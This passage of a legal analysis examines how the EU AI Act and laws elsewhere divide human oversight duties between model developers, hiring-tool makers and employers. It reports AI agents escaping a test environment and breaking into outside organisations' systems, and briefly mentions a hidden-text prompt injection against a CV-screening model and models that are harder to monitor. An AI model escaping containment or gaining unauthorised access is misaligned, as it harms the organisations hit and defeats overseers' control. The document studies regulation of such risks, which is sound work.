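The drafters may have left the gap by mistake. Article 4a names foundation models in its opening sentence, but all six of its definitions refer only to AI systems, as if somebody had added foundation models to a finished text. The cross-reference is also careless, because it includes Article 28a, which protects small companies from unfair contract terms and has little to do with human dignity or oversight. Kutterer notes that placing the rules for models among those for high-risk uses led to inconsistencies, and the gap could be one of them.

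Alternatively, the drafters may have thought that Articles 28 and 28b already provided for enough oversight through other requirements. A predictable and interpretable model would help an overseer understand a system's limits and interpret its output. Corrigibility could help the overseer override and stop the system. In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The Parliament did not define the word and may have meant only that developers should be able to fix a model's mistakes.

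Articles 28 and 28b also gave downstream providers a good deal of help. The AI developer's instructions had to enable them to comply with their own obligations, which for a high-risk system include Article 14. If a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, Article 28 also required the developer to provide technical access or other assistance, and the two companies had to agree in writing on what the developer would supply. The software firm could have used these rules to ask for advance notice of model updates, so it could check whether its explanations of the scores were still accurate.

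Recital 60h came closest to mentioning oversight of a model. It called for developers' internal assessments to focus on gaining "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model". But the recital was about what a developer should achieve through testing, partly because outside auditors did not yet have settled methods, and not about a person watching the model at work.

Together, these provisions only partly substitute for human oversight. A model can be interpretable and corrigible and still run overnight with nobody watching. None of the duties dealt with automation bias, which depends on the overseer as much as on the model. The help for downstream providers mattered mainly when they were building a high-risk system. The maker of the supermarket's recipe tool, for example, would have received the instructions but would not have had to comply with Article 14.

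The second explanation accounts for more of the text, since the Parliament gave deployers explicit oversight duties and required developers to support the companies between them and deployers. It does not explain why Article 4a applied the principle to foundation models at all. Most likely, the Parliament expected people to oversee finished systems, added foundation models to Article 4a for completeness, and did not check whether it had specified what the oversight principle meant for them. This is an inference from the wording, and no recital confirms it.

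Outside readers did not find an oversight duty in Article 28b either. The day after the vote, Stanford researchers published grades for ten model providers in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They had found 22 requirements for foundation-model providers in the Parliament's text and assessed the 12 they could check from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They scored each provider from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points.

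None of the 12 criteria concerned human oversight. A provider could have scored the full 48 points even if nobody could stop the systems that ran on its model. The highest score was 75%, for Hugging Face, which was graded on the open BLOOM model. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25%. Providers did worst on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing.

The grading is only weak evidence of the Parliament's intentions. Bommasani and colleagues were interested mainly in transparency, and they acknowledged leaving out some of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside. They did notice that developers who released their models openly tended to disclose more about data and computing but had more trouble monitoring or controlling how others used the models. They urged the EU to consider stronger deployment requirements, and in the following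 months they discussed the Act extensively with legislators, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

### The negotiations of late 2023

The negotiators now had two ways to regulate the same technology. The Council would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and the Parliament had written a shorter list of duties for foundation models.

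Microsoft preferred the Parliament's approach. In its September lobbying paper, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), it asked negotiators to delete the Council's Articles 4a to 4c, arguing that they would "essentially pre-classify" all general-purpose systems as high-risk, including many that pose little risk. This was somewhat overstated, because Article 4b covered only systems that might have a high-risk use and Article 4c allowed exceptions. But the worry had a basis, because almost any capable chatbot might have a high-risk use.

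Microsoft also asked negotiators to shorten Article 28b by removing predictability and interpretability from the list of design requirements, because both depend heavily on decisions by the companies that build applications. The argument has some force, since in the hiring tool the software firm writes the scoring instructions and decides whether recruiters see a reason beside each score. But the firm cannot make up for a model whose stated reasons have little to do with how it reached the score. In its paper, Microsoft goes through Article 28b almost point by point and never objects to an oversight duty, presumably because it did not see one there.

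In November the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the Council, began circulating compromises. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that on 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation-model providers. Under the proposal, the Commission could demand access to a model, and "high-impact" models would face adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. These measures would have increased supervision of companies without adding human oversight of systems.

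The presidency sent governments a merged text on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency wrote that the Council and the Parliament had focused on different parts of the supply chain but seemed to have the same concerns. It proposed regulating "general-purpose AI models" with "only very limited obligations" and letting codes of practice fill in the details. All providers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream providers, respect copyright, summarise their training data and mark AI-generated content. Providers of the most capable models would also have to deal with systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack.

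The compromise removed interpretability and corrigibility from the list but kept the duty to inform downstream providers. If the Parliament had been relying on interpretability and corrigibility to stand in for human oversight, much of that substitute was removed too.

The rules for general-purpose systems still included human oversight at this stage. The same November draft covered these systems in a separate article, provisionally called Article Z. If deployers could use such a system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to list those purposes and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. This repeated the Council's 2022 idea but made the exemption stricter. Under a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses should also take technical measures to prevent them, such as making the system refuse certain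 prompts. A chatbot's maker could not have relied on its terms of service alone if the chatbot still ranked job applicants on request.

The next available draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, omits Article Z. The November text had raised the possibility of moving the article into Article 28, so the omission alone does not prove that negotiators had rejected it. But the adopted Act contains no equivalent, and its rules apply to a chatbot according to its intended purpose, not every use it is capable of.

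The December draft also limited the duty to evaluate models to those with systemic risk, but it brought more models into that class. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the November threshold. A recital listed risks that deserved attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Negotiators therefore knew that people might lose control of a model. They treated this as a risk for the developer to assess, and did not require anyone to have the means to intervene while the model was in use.

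Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, and Articles 53 and 55 of the 2024 Act contain the resulting model duties. The Act kept the duties to document general-purpose models and give information to downstream providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. It kept the Parliament's duties to mitigate risks and ensure cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk, and the mitigation duty now covers only systemic risks. It dropped the duties to set up a quality management system and to register every model. It also dropped the requirements to design models for predictability, interpretability and corrigibility, to reduce their energy use, and to build in safeguards against illegal content. For data governance, providers now mainly have to document how they selected their data and looked for bias.

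### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

According to its notes, the presidency wanted to merge the two positions, respond to governments' comments and keep the obligations limited. In November, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, which gave the presidency a strong reason to propose a short list of obligations. Kutterer describes the regulation of model providers as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied issues in the negotiations.

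None of this specifically concerns human oversight. The sequence of events also cannot show whose arguments persuaded the negotiators. They deleted both the Council's articles and the two design requirements that Microsoft had criticised, but they also deleted corrigibility, which was not on Microsoft's list of requests, and they had several governments to satisfy.

The decision to regulate models instead of systems probably mattered more. Article 14 assumes a product with a screen, a user and a purpose, and a model may have none of these until another company adds them. The Council's 2022 text and Article Z, which started from systems, included human oversight, while the Parliament's Article 28b and the final rules, which started from models, left it out.

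The French draft of May 2022 is an exception to this pattern because it regulated general-purpose systems but still left oversight out. Its drafters and the later ones may have assumed that oversight was a job for the companies that build and use the finished product, but no draft gives this as a reason.

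## What do general-purpose model providers owe today that helps people oversee AI?

The duties of companies that supply general-purpose models can help people oversee the products built on those models, but none requires a person to oversee the model itself while it is in use.

### Documentation for authorities and for other companies

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but these two duties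 do little for oversight.

Two annexes list what the documentation must contain. Under Annex XI, the developer of the AI model behind the supermarket chain's hiring tool must tell the authorities how it trained the model, why it made its main design choices, where its data came from and how it looked for bias. Article 53 also requires it to give them its evaluation results. Under Annex XII, the software firm that makes the hiring tool gets a shorter description, which covers the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, the tools needed to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data. Annex XII does not mention evaluation results, error rates or known failures.

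*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper by academics and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, treats this difference as a serious obstacle. The software firm must by law show that its tool meets the high-risk requirements, but the more detailed information that would help it do so goes only to the authorities.

However, Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 requires the documentation to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own obligations. For the hiring tool, those will include the obligations in Article 14. The software firm could therefore argue that the developer must tell it how often the model misreads Polish CVs. The developer could reply that the same paragraph protects trade secrets and confidential business information. No court has yet decided how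 much Article 53's general wording adds to the list in Annex XII.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A firm that builds on such a model may get less documentation, but its engineers can examine the model themselves.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

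These duties may protect job applicants without giving the recruiter any new information. Suppose the developer's testers find that hidden white text in a document can make the model ignore its instructions. The developer may train the model to resist the trick, which would help every tool built on it. But if the fix works only sometimes, Article 55 does not require the developer to warn the software firm, which would have to rely on Article 53's general wording about limitations. Incident reports also go to authorities, not to the companies that use the model.

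Many ordinary failures may also be too small to count as systemic risks. If a model misread foreign certificates in one hiring tool, that failure would probably not qualify. If several hundred hiring tools used the same model, a lawyer could argue that the failure was a systemic risk, because the Act's definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale through the supply chain.

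Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 contains the word "oversight" or requires a provider to appoint overseers, give them a stop control or have anyone review the model's outputs. But Article 55's duty to mitigate risk is open-ended and might require similar measures in a particular case. If a company ran thousands of agents on its own model and had no adequate way to contain them except staff who could halt them, the AI Office could argue that Article 55 required such staff. It would first have to show that the company's other measures were inadequate.

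### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, and those that don't must show compliance in another adequate way. The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus that codes do not create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU through a formal act.

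The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk and lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also lists the level of human oversight as a factor that can affect risk, and its suggested safety measures include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs.

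A company that follows the Code therefore has to ask whether people could lose control of its model, which is close to asking whether they can oversee it. But the company can choose from a wide range of remedies, including training the model to accept shutdown, filtering requests automatically, or restricting who can use it, none of which requires a person to monitor the model. The Code also focuses on large-scale harm, so its meaning of loss of control does not cover a recruiter who loses control of a hiring decision because they cannot change a ranking.

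### Why "risk oversight" is a job for the board

Commitment 8 of the Code covers "who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk", according to the European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026). The commitment divides that responsibility into four parts. Its phrase "risk oversight" could easily be mistaken for human oversight.

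| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages its risks | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks from a particular activity | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Telling the board independently whether the arrangements work | The head of internal audit |

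Companies must describe in their safety frameworks how they divide responsibility. They must give the people who hold those responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and their management bodies must oversee this. They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission compares these measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

A board committee could do all this well by meeting four times a year and reading reports. Like the supermarket's directors, its members would supervise managers, and they might never see an output or be able to stop the model. The committee could decide that the company needs engineers on duty day and night who can halt its agents. That would be human oversight, but Commitment 8 leaves the decision to the company.

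### When a model company takes on Article 14 duties

A model company owes Article 14 duties if it also provides a high-risk AI system. For example, an AI developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model has the duties of a high-risk system provider as well as those of a model provider. The same can happen if the company markets its general chatbot for uses that include recruitment.

Under Article 25, a model company can become a provider in the same three ways a deployer can. For example, it might buy a start-up's hiring tool and sell it under its own name, though the two companies can divide the provider's duties by contract.

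More often, Article 25 will place the duties on someone other than the developer. Suppose the supermarket chain sets up the developer's general chatbot to rank job applicants, although the developer has consistently excluded use in recruitment. The chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the developer stops being the provider of that system. The chain, whose expertise is in retail, would then have to supply the stop function and the explanation of the scores.

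Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends the general pattern on the principle that responsibility should follow control. The creator of a model cannot make sure that a person is "in the loop" in somebody else's office, so the organisation that runs the office should do it. The argument is convincing for the recruiter's screen and working hours. It is weaker for stopping the system, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer's access, although it cannot stop people from using a model it has released for anyone to download.

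Retraining can also create duties. If the software firm trains the model further on ten years of hiring decisions, it may become the provider of a new model. Teichmann notes that the firm's documentation should then focus on its changes, but that it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new one. Retraining also makes the original developer's documentation less useful, since the model may now behave differently.

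### Cooperation duties and terms of use

Article 25 requires suppliers and system providers to cooperate, and it could give the software firm much more than Annex XII does. Like Article 14, these duties do not yet apply to hiring tools.

When someone turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help must include, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. A recruiter would benefit from all three, because a software team that knows how a system tends to fail can design a screen that makes those failures visible.

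But the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A sentence in its terms of use might be enough. The supermarket chain that turned a chatbot into a hiring tool would then owe all of a provider's duties, with no right under this paragraph to the original provider's help. The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a company that has refused a use should not have to help customers who ignore the refusal, but it also gives companies a reason to exclude high-risk uses they know some customers want.

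A different paragraph, Article 25(4), applies to the software firm, which buys access to a model and builds its own system. The firm and the AI developer must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. This paragraph has no exception for uses that the developer's terms prohibit. But a developer that bans use in recruitment is unlikely to sign such an agreement, and the firm would break its contract by building the tool anyway, so it would have to find another model.

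Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that lets anyone download its model may therefore have to make written agreements with companies it does not know, even though Article 53 excuses it from writing the Annex XII documentation for them. This seems hard to put into practice.

The value of the written agreement depends on the software firm's bargaining power. A firm with twenty employees can ask a large AI developer for its model's error rates in Polish, but the developer may offer every customer the same standard contract. The AI Office can publish voluntary model contract terms to help. It had not done so when *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* appeared, although other groups had drafted clauses, including some for public bodies that buy AI systems.

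A developer's terms of use do not remove its duties under Article 53. A developer that forbids the use of its model for recruitment must still document the model for companies that intend to integrate it, and Annex XII requires that documentation to include the acceptable use policy.

### How much the hiring tool depends on the model company

The software firm will have to give recruiters the five abilities in Article 14. Some of these depend heavily on the model and others hardly at all.

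| Ability | What the firm can build alone | What it needs from the model company | Does Annex XII secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool and notice anomalies | Tests on its own CVs, charts of scores, alerts | Evaluation results, known weaknesses, notice of changes | Partly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Screen design, reminders, test exercises | Very little | No, but the firm can manage without it |
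| Interpret the score | Separate scores for each requirement, tests with altered CVs | Access to the model's inner workings | No |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | All of it, if the model only produces scores | Nothing, unless the model can act by itself | Mostly unnecessary |
| Intervene or stop | A hold on letters, a switch that stops requests to the model | A way to cancel work on the model company's servers | No |

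The firm can learn a good deal about the model by testing it. But if it runs 500 CVs through the tool and finds no serious misreadings, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, or 54 of the supermarket's nine thousand applicants. If none of the 500 came from Portugal, the firm would learn nothing about how the tool reads Portuguese certificates. The developer's own evaluation results may already contain the answer. Article 53 lets the authorities request those results but does not expressly give the firm access to them.

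The model can also change after the tests. If the developer replaces it with a new version under the same name, scores may shift suddenly, and the recruiter will see an anomaly that the software firm cannot explain. Article 53 requires the developer to keep documentation up to date, but not to give advance notice of changes or keep the old version available. The firm should try to get both in its contract. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests further measures the firm can take, including version control, a fallback for when the model fails, and monitoring for unusual outputs.

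Interpreting the score is the hardest problem. The model's own explanation may be unreliable, so a better test is to delete one line of the CV at a time and see how the score changes. For a 40-line CV, this takes 40 extra requests to the model, or 360,000 for 9,000 applicants, so the firm might run the test only when a recruiter asks for it. And if the unaltered CV scores 61 on one run and 64 on the next, a three-point change after deleting a line may not be due to the deletion.

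With an open model, the firm's engineers could also use methods that look inside the model to trace which parts of the CV influenced the score. These methods are imperfect, and the firm usually cannot use them on a closed model. Annex XII does not require the developer to provide access to the model's internals. A written agreement under Article 25(4) could require it, if the developer accepts that the firm needs this access to comply with Article 14.

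Automation bias depends much less on the model company, because the remedies are better screen design and working conditions. The model matters slightly because a fluent explanation can make a bad score look convincing, but the firm can hide the explanation until the recruiter has recorded a view.

If the model only produces scores, the firm can let the recruiter override the tool without the developer's help, because the firm stores the rankings and can make them editable. Overriding is harder if the firm uses the model as an agent that sends letters and updates records, because the recruiter then needs a list of everything the agent did and a way to undo it. Annex XII requires the developer to describe, where applicable, how the model can interact with outside software, but not to make those interactions reversible.

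The firm can also stop a simple hiring tool without the developer's help, by sending no more CVs to the model and holding the letters. If an agent is working through the queue on the developer's servers, closing the recruiter's screen might not stop it, so the firm needs a reliable command to cancel the task. Annex XII would require the developer to describe the technical means for integrating the model, which might include such a command if one exists, but it does not require the developer to create one.

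### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, acting for the Commission, can demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems and impose fines, according to Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

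The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than thirty providers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

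The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes two cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

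Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in October and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Articles 53 and 55 contain no such rule for models. But Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, all of which bear on the duties in Article 55.

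Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development. The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale in the EU and on whether an agent's escape turns a closed test into a real-world one.

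In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for human oversight because a person who cannot follow what an agent is doing has little basis for stopping it. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims.

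The Commission has not yet fined a model provider or withdrawn a model. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them in December or January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

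### When one company makes both the model and the system

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems. Under Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, it alone is responsible for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by selling its hiring tool through a subsidiary. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

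Once Article 14 applies, if the AI developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office will therefore be responsible for checking whether recruiters can understand, override and stop it. The Office will be able to inspect the developer's premises in the EU, order the developer to provide access to the tool and explain it, and make the developer's promises binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make the developer comply.

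The supermarket chain would still answer to its national authority, because it is not part of the developer's group. The national authority and the AI Office would therefore each supervise part of how a single tool is built and used. Suppose recruiters accept every ranking. The developer says the chain gives recruiters too little time, and the chain says the override button does not work. The national authority can investigate the chain's staffing, but it has to ask the AI Office to investigate the button. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

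If the independent software firm makes the tool, the national authority supervises both the firm and the supermarket chain, and the AI Office supervises only the model. A national inspector who cannot finish an investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The software firm cannot make such a request, but it can complain about the developer through a channel the AI Office has opened for downstream providers. Gao says this channel covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

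## How do laws outside the EU divide oversight duties?

Laws outside the EU only partly follow the EU's approach. No law in the table requires developers to have people oversee their general-purpose models while the models are in use. South Korea's and Colorado's laws both require some human involvement in consequential decisions such as hiring. But they assign the duty to different companies and apply it at different times, and neither describes it in as much detail as Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

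| Instrument | Who is bound | Oversight wording | Can it be enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Nobody legally | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Countries that ratify it, and the EU | "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | Not yet in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Businesses that supply high-impact AI | "Human management and supervision" (translation) | Yes, but mostly deferred during 2026 |
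| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Businesses that supply high-performance AI | No human oversight duty | Yes, but mostly deferred during 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024 text) | Companies that use AI for consequential decisions | An appeal must, "if technically feasible, allow for human review" | By the state attorney general, once in force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the largest models | Must address models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Yes, by the state attorney general |
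| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Developers of the largest models | No human oversight duty | From January 2027 |

These laws are not a representative sample. Langer and colleagues mention that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though less specifically than the EU does. The legal scholar Sangchul Park writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the US federal government, the United Kingdom, India and Japan have instead preferred to adapt the rules of particular sectors.

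### Two international statements of principle

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers AI systems of every kind and calls on "AI actors" to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". AI actors are everyone who plays an active role in a system's life cycle, which includes building the model. The principle therefore applies to the developer of the model behind the supermarket chain's hiring tool, as well as to the software firm and the chain itself.

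The words "such as" make oversight one example of a safeguard, so a company could choose another. Digital Policy Alert notes that the reference to oversight replaced "human determination" in the 2024 revision. The revision also added a more concrete provision that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is close to the stop function in Article 14, but it is not limited to high-risk systems.

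OECD recommendations are not legally binding. They express a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments to do their best to implement them. This standard resembles the "best efforts" in the European Parliament's abandoned Article 4a, except that Article 4a would have applied to companies.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty. Article 8 of its Framework Convention requires each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The duty falls on the parties, which are states and the EU, and they decide what to require of companies.

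"Oversight" in Article 8 also covers the supervision of companies. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe counts audits, technical standards, data protection authorities and public consultations as forms of oversight, and only encourages governments to include human oversight. A government could probably satisfy the article with a well-staffed regulator, even if nobody could stop the systems companies were using.

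Article 15 provides a firmer basis for human oversight because it requires effective procedural safeguards for people when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after a decision, as an example of such a safeguard. It calls for reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", the same words as in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The treaty therefore also combines a loose principle for AI generally with stricter requirements for consequential decisions. However, the explicit reference to human review is in the report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

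The treaty also gives governments more choice in how they regulate private companies than public bodies. They must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, they can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will implement the treaty mainly through the AI Act, so ratifying it adds little to what the supermarket chain already has to do.

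According to the Council of Europe, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. Even if four member states had ratified the treaty the next day, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

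### South Korea puts the duty on suppliers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Act has no general human oversight obligation and requires oversight only for "high-impact" AI. Park traces the term "high-impact" to a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

A high-impact system is one that is used in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, includes drinking water, student assessment, and evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". The hiring tool would almost certainly qualify. The Korean government can also add areas by decree, which the European Commission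 cannot. For example, AI companions for lonely people could become high-impact if the government found that they seriously affected safety or fundamental rights.

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act sets out what suppliers of high-impact AI must do. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* gives the oversight item in English as "Human management and supervision of High-impact AI". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes this to mean a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. Other items, including a plan for explaining the system's results, would help an overseer, but the oversight item mentions neither automation bias nor a stop button. The science ministry has published more detailed guidelines, which Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes as interpretive and not legally binding.

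The larger difference from EU law is who has to act. The Korean Act binds AI developers and businesses that offer products or services using other companies' AI. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that the Act does not bind users, because they only use what others provide. The supermarket chain would probably count as a user, since it buys the hiring tool only for its own recruitment. EU law will require the chain to appoint a competent overseer, whereas Korean law requires the software firm to ensure human supervision of the tool, even though the firm neither employs the recruiters who use it nor sets their targets.

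Park blames the rules the science ministry wrote after the Act passed. In Park's account, the original structure protected "affected persons", such as job applicants, from both developers and deployers. The ministry's rules instead protect "users", including companies that deploy AI, from their suppliers. Park objects that developers must now protect sophisticated deployers who often control how a system operates.

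The objection applies especially to human oversight. A software firm can build an override button and require customers by contract to train their staff, but only the chain can give its recruiters enough time to use the button. Park reports that a presidential council has called for amendments to the Act to correct such flaws.

The penalties are small. The science ministry can order a business that breaches Article 34 to correct or suspend the activity, and can fine it up to 30 million won (less than €20,000) if it ignores the order. DLA Piper lists no separate fine for failing to supervise a high-impact system, although the ministry can directly fine a business that fails to tell users about such a system.

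The ministry has also introduced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines unless there is serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. A critical article, IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A software firm in Seoul therefore already has an oversight duty but little reason to fear a penalty, while a firm selling the same tool in Warsaw has no such duty until December 2027 but could then be fined millions of euros.

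Korea has separate rules for "high-performance" AI. Cooley reports that these apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold EU negotiators agreed on for the most capable models. Suppliers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to manage them. DLA Piper mentions no human oversight duty among these requirements, even though Korea wrote its rules for AI systems, not models. Regulating systems therefore does not guarantee an oversight duty, as the French presidency's draft of the EU Act also showed.

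A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and its supplier must then follow both sets of rules. A developer that sold its most powerful AI system as a hiring tool would have to ensure human supervision because of the tool's purpose, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The same is true under EU law.

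### Colorado offers human review after a rejection

Colorado's 2024 AI Act involves a human later in the process, after a decision has been made. It covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If the decision goes against someone, the company using the system must explain the main reasons and let them correct wrong personal data. It must also offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, unless that would not be in the person's interest, for example because a delay could endanger their life.

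Reviewing only the appeals could take much less time than checking every decision. Suppose the supermarket chain rejects 8,700 of its 9,000 applicants and 2% of them appeal. A recruiter would need 58 hours to spend 20 minutes on each of the 174 appeals, compared with 450 hours to spend three minutes on every application. Applicants could also point out what the tool got wrong.

But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. If the tool gave women slightly lower scores, each rejected woman would see only her own result and might reasonably assume that someone better had got the job. An overseer of the kind Article 14 describes could notice the pattern and stop the tool before more rejections went out. The Colorado Act did require developers to document how an individual should monitor the system in use, but its most specific human safeguard was the appeal.

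In August 2025 Colorado moved the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, but did not settle the dispute over what the Act should require. The 2024 text shows how the state first approached the problem, but it may not describe companies' obligations at the end of 2026.

### California and New York regulate developers' safety plans

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish information about each new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death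 or serious injury.

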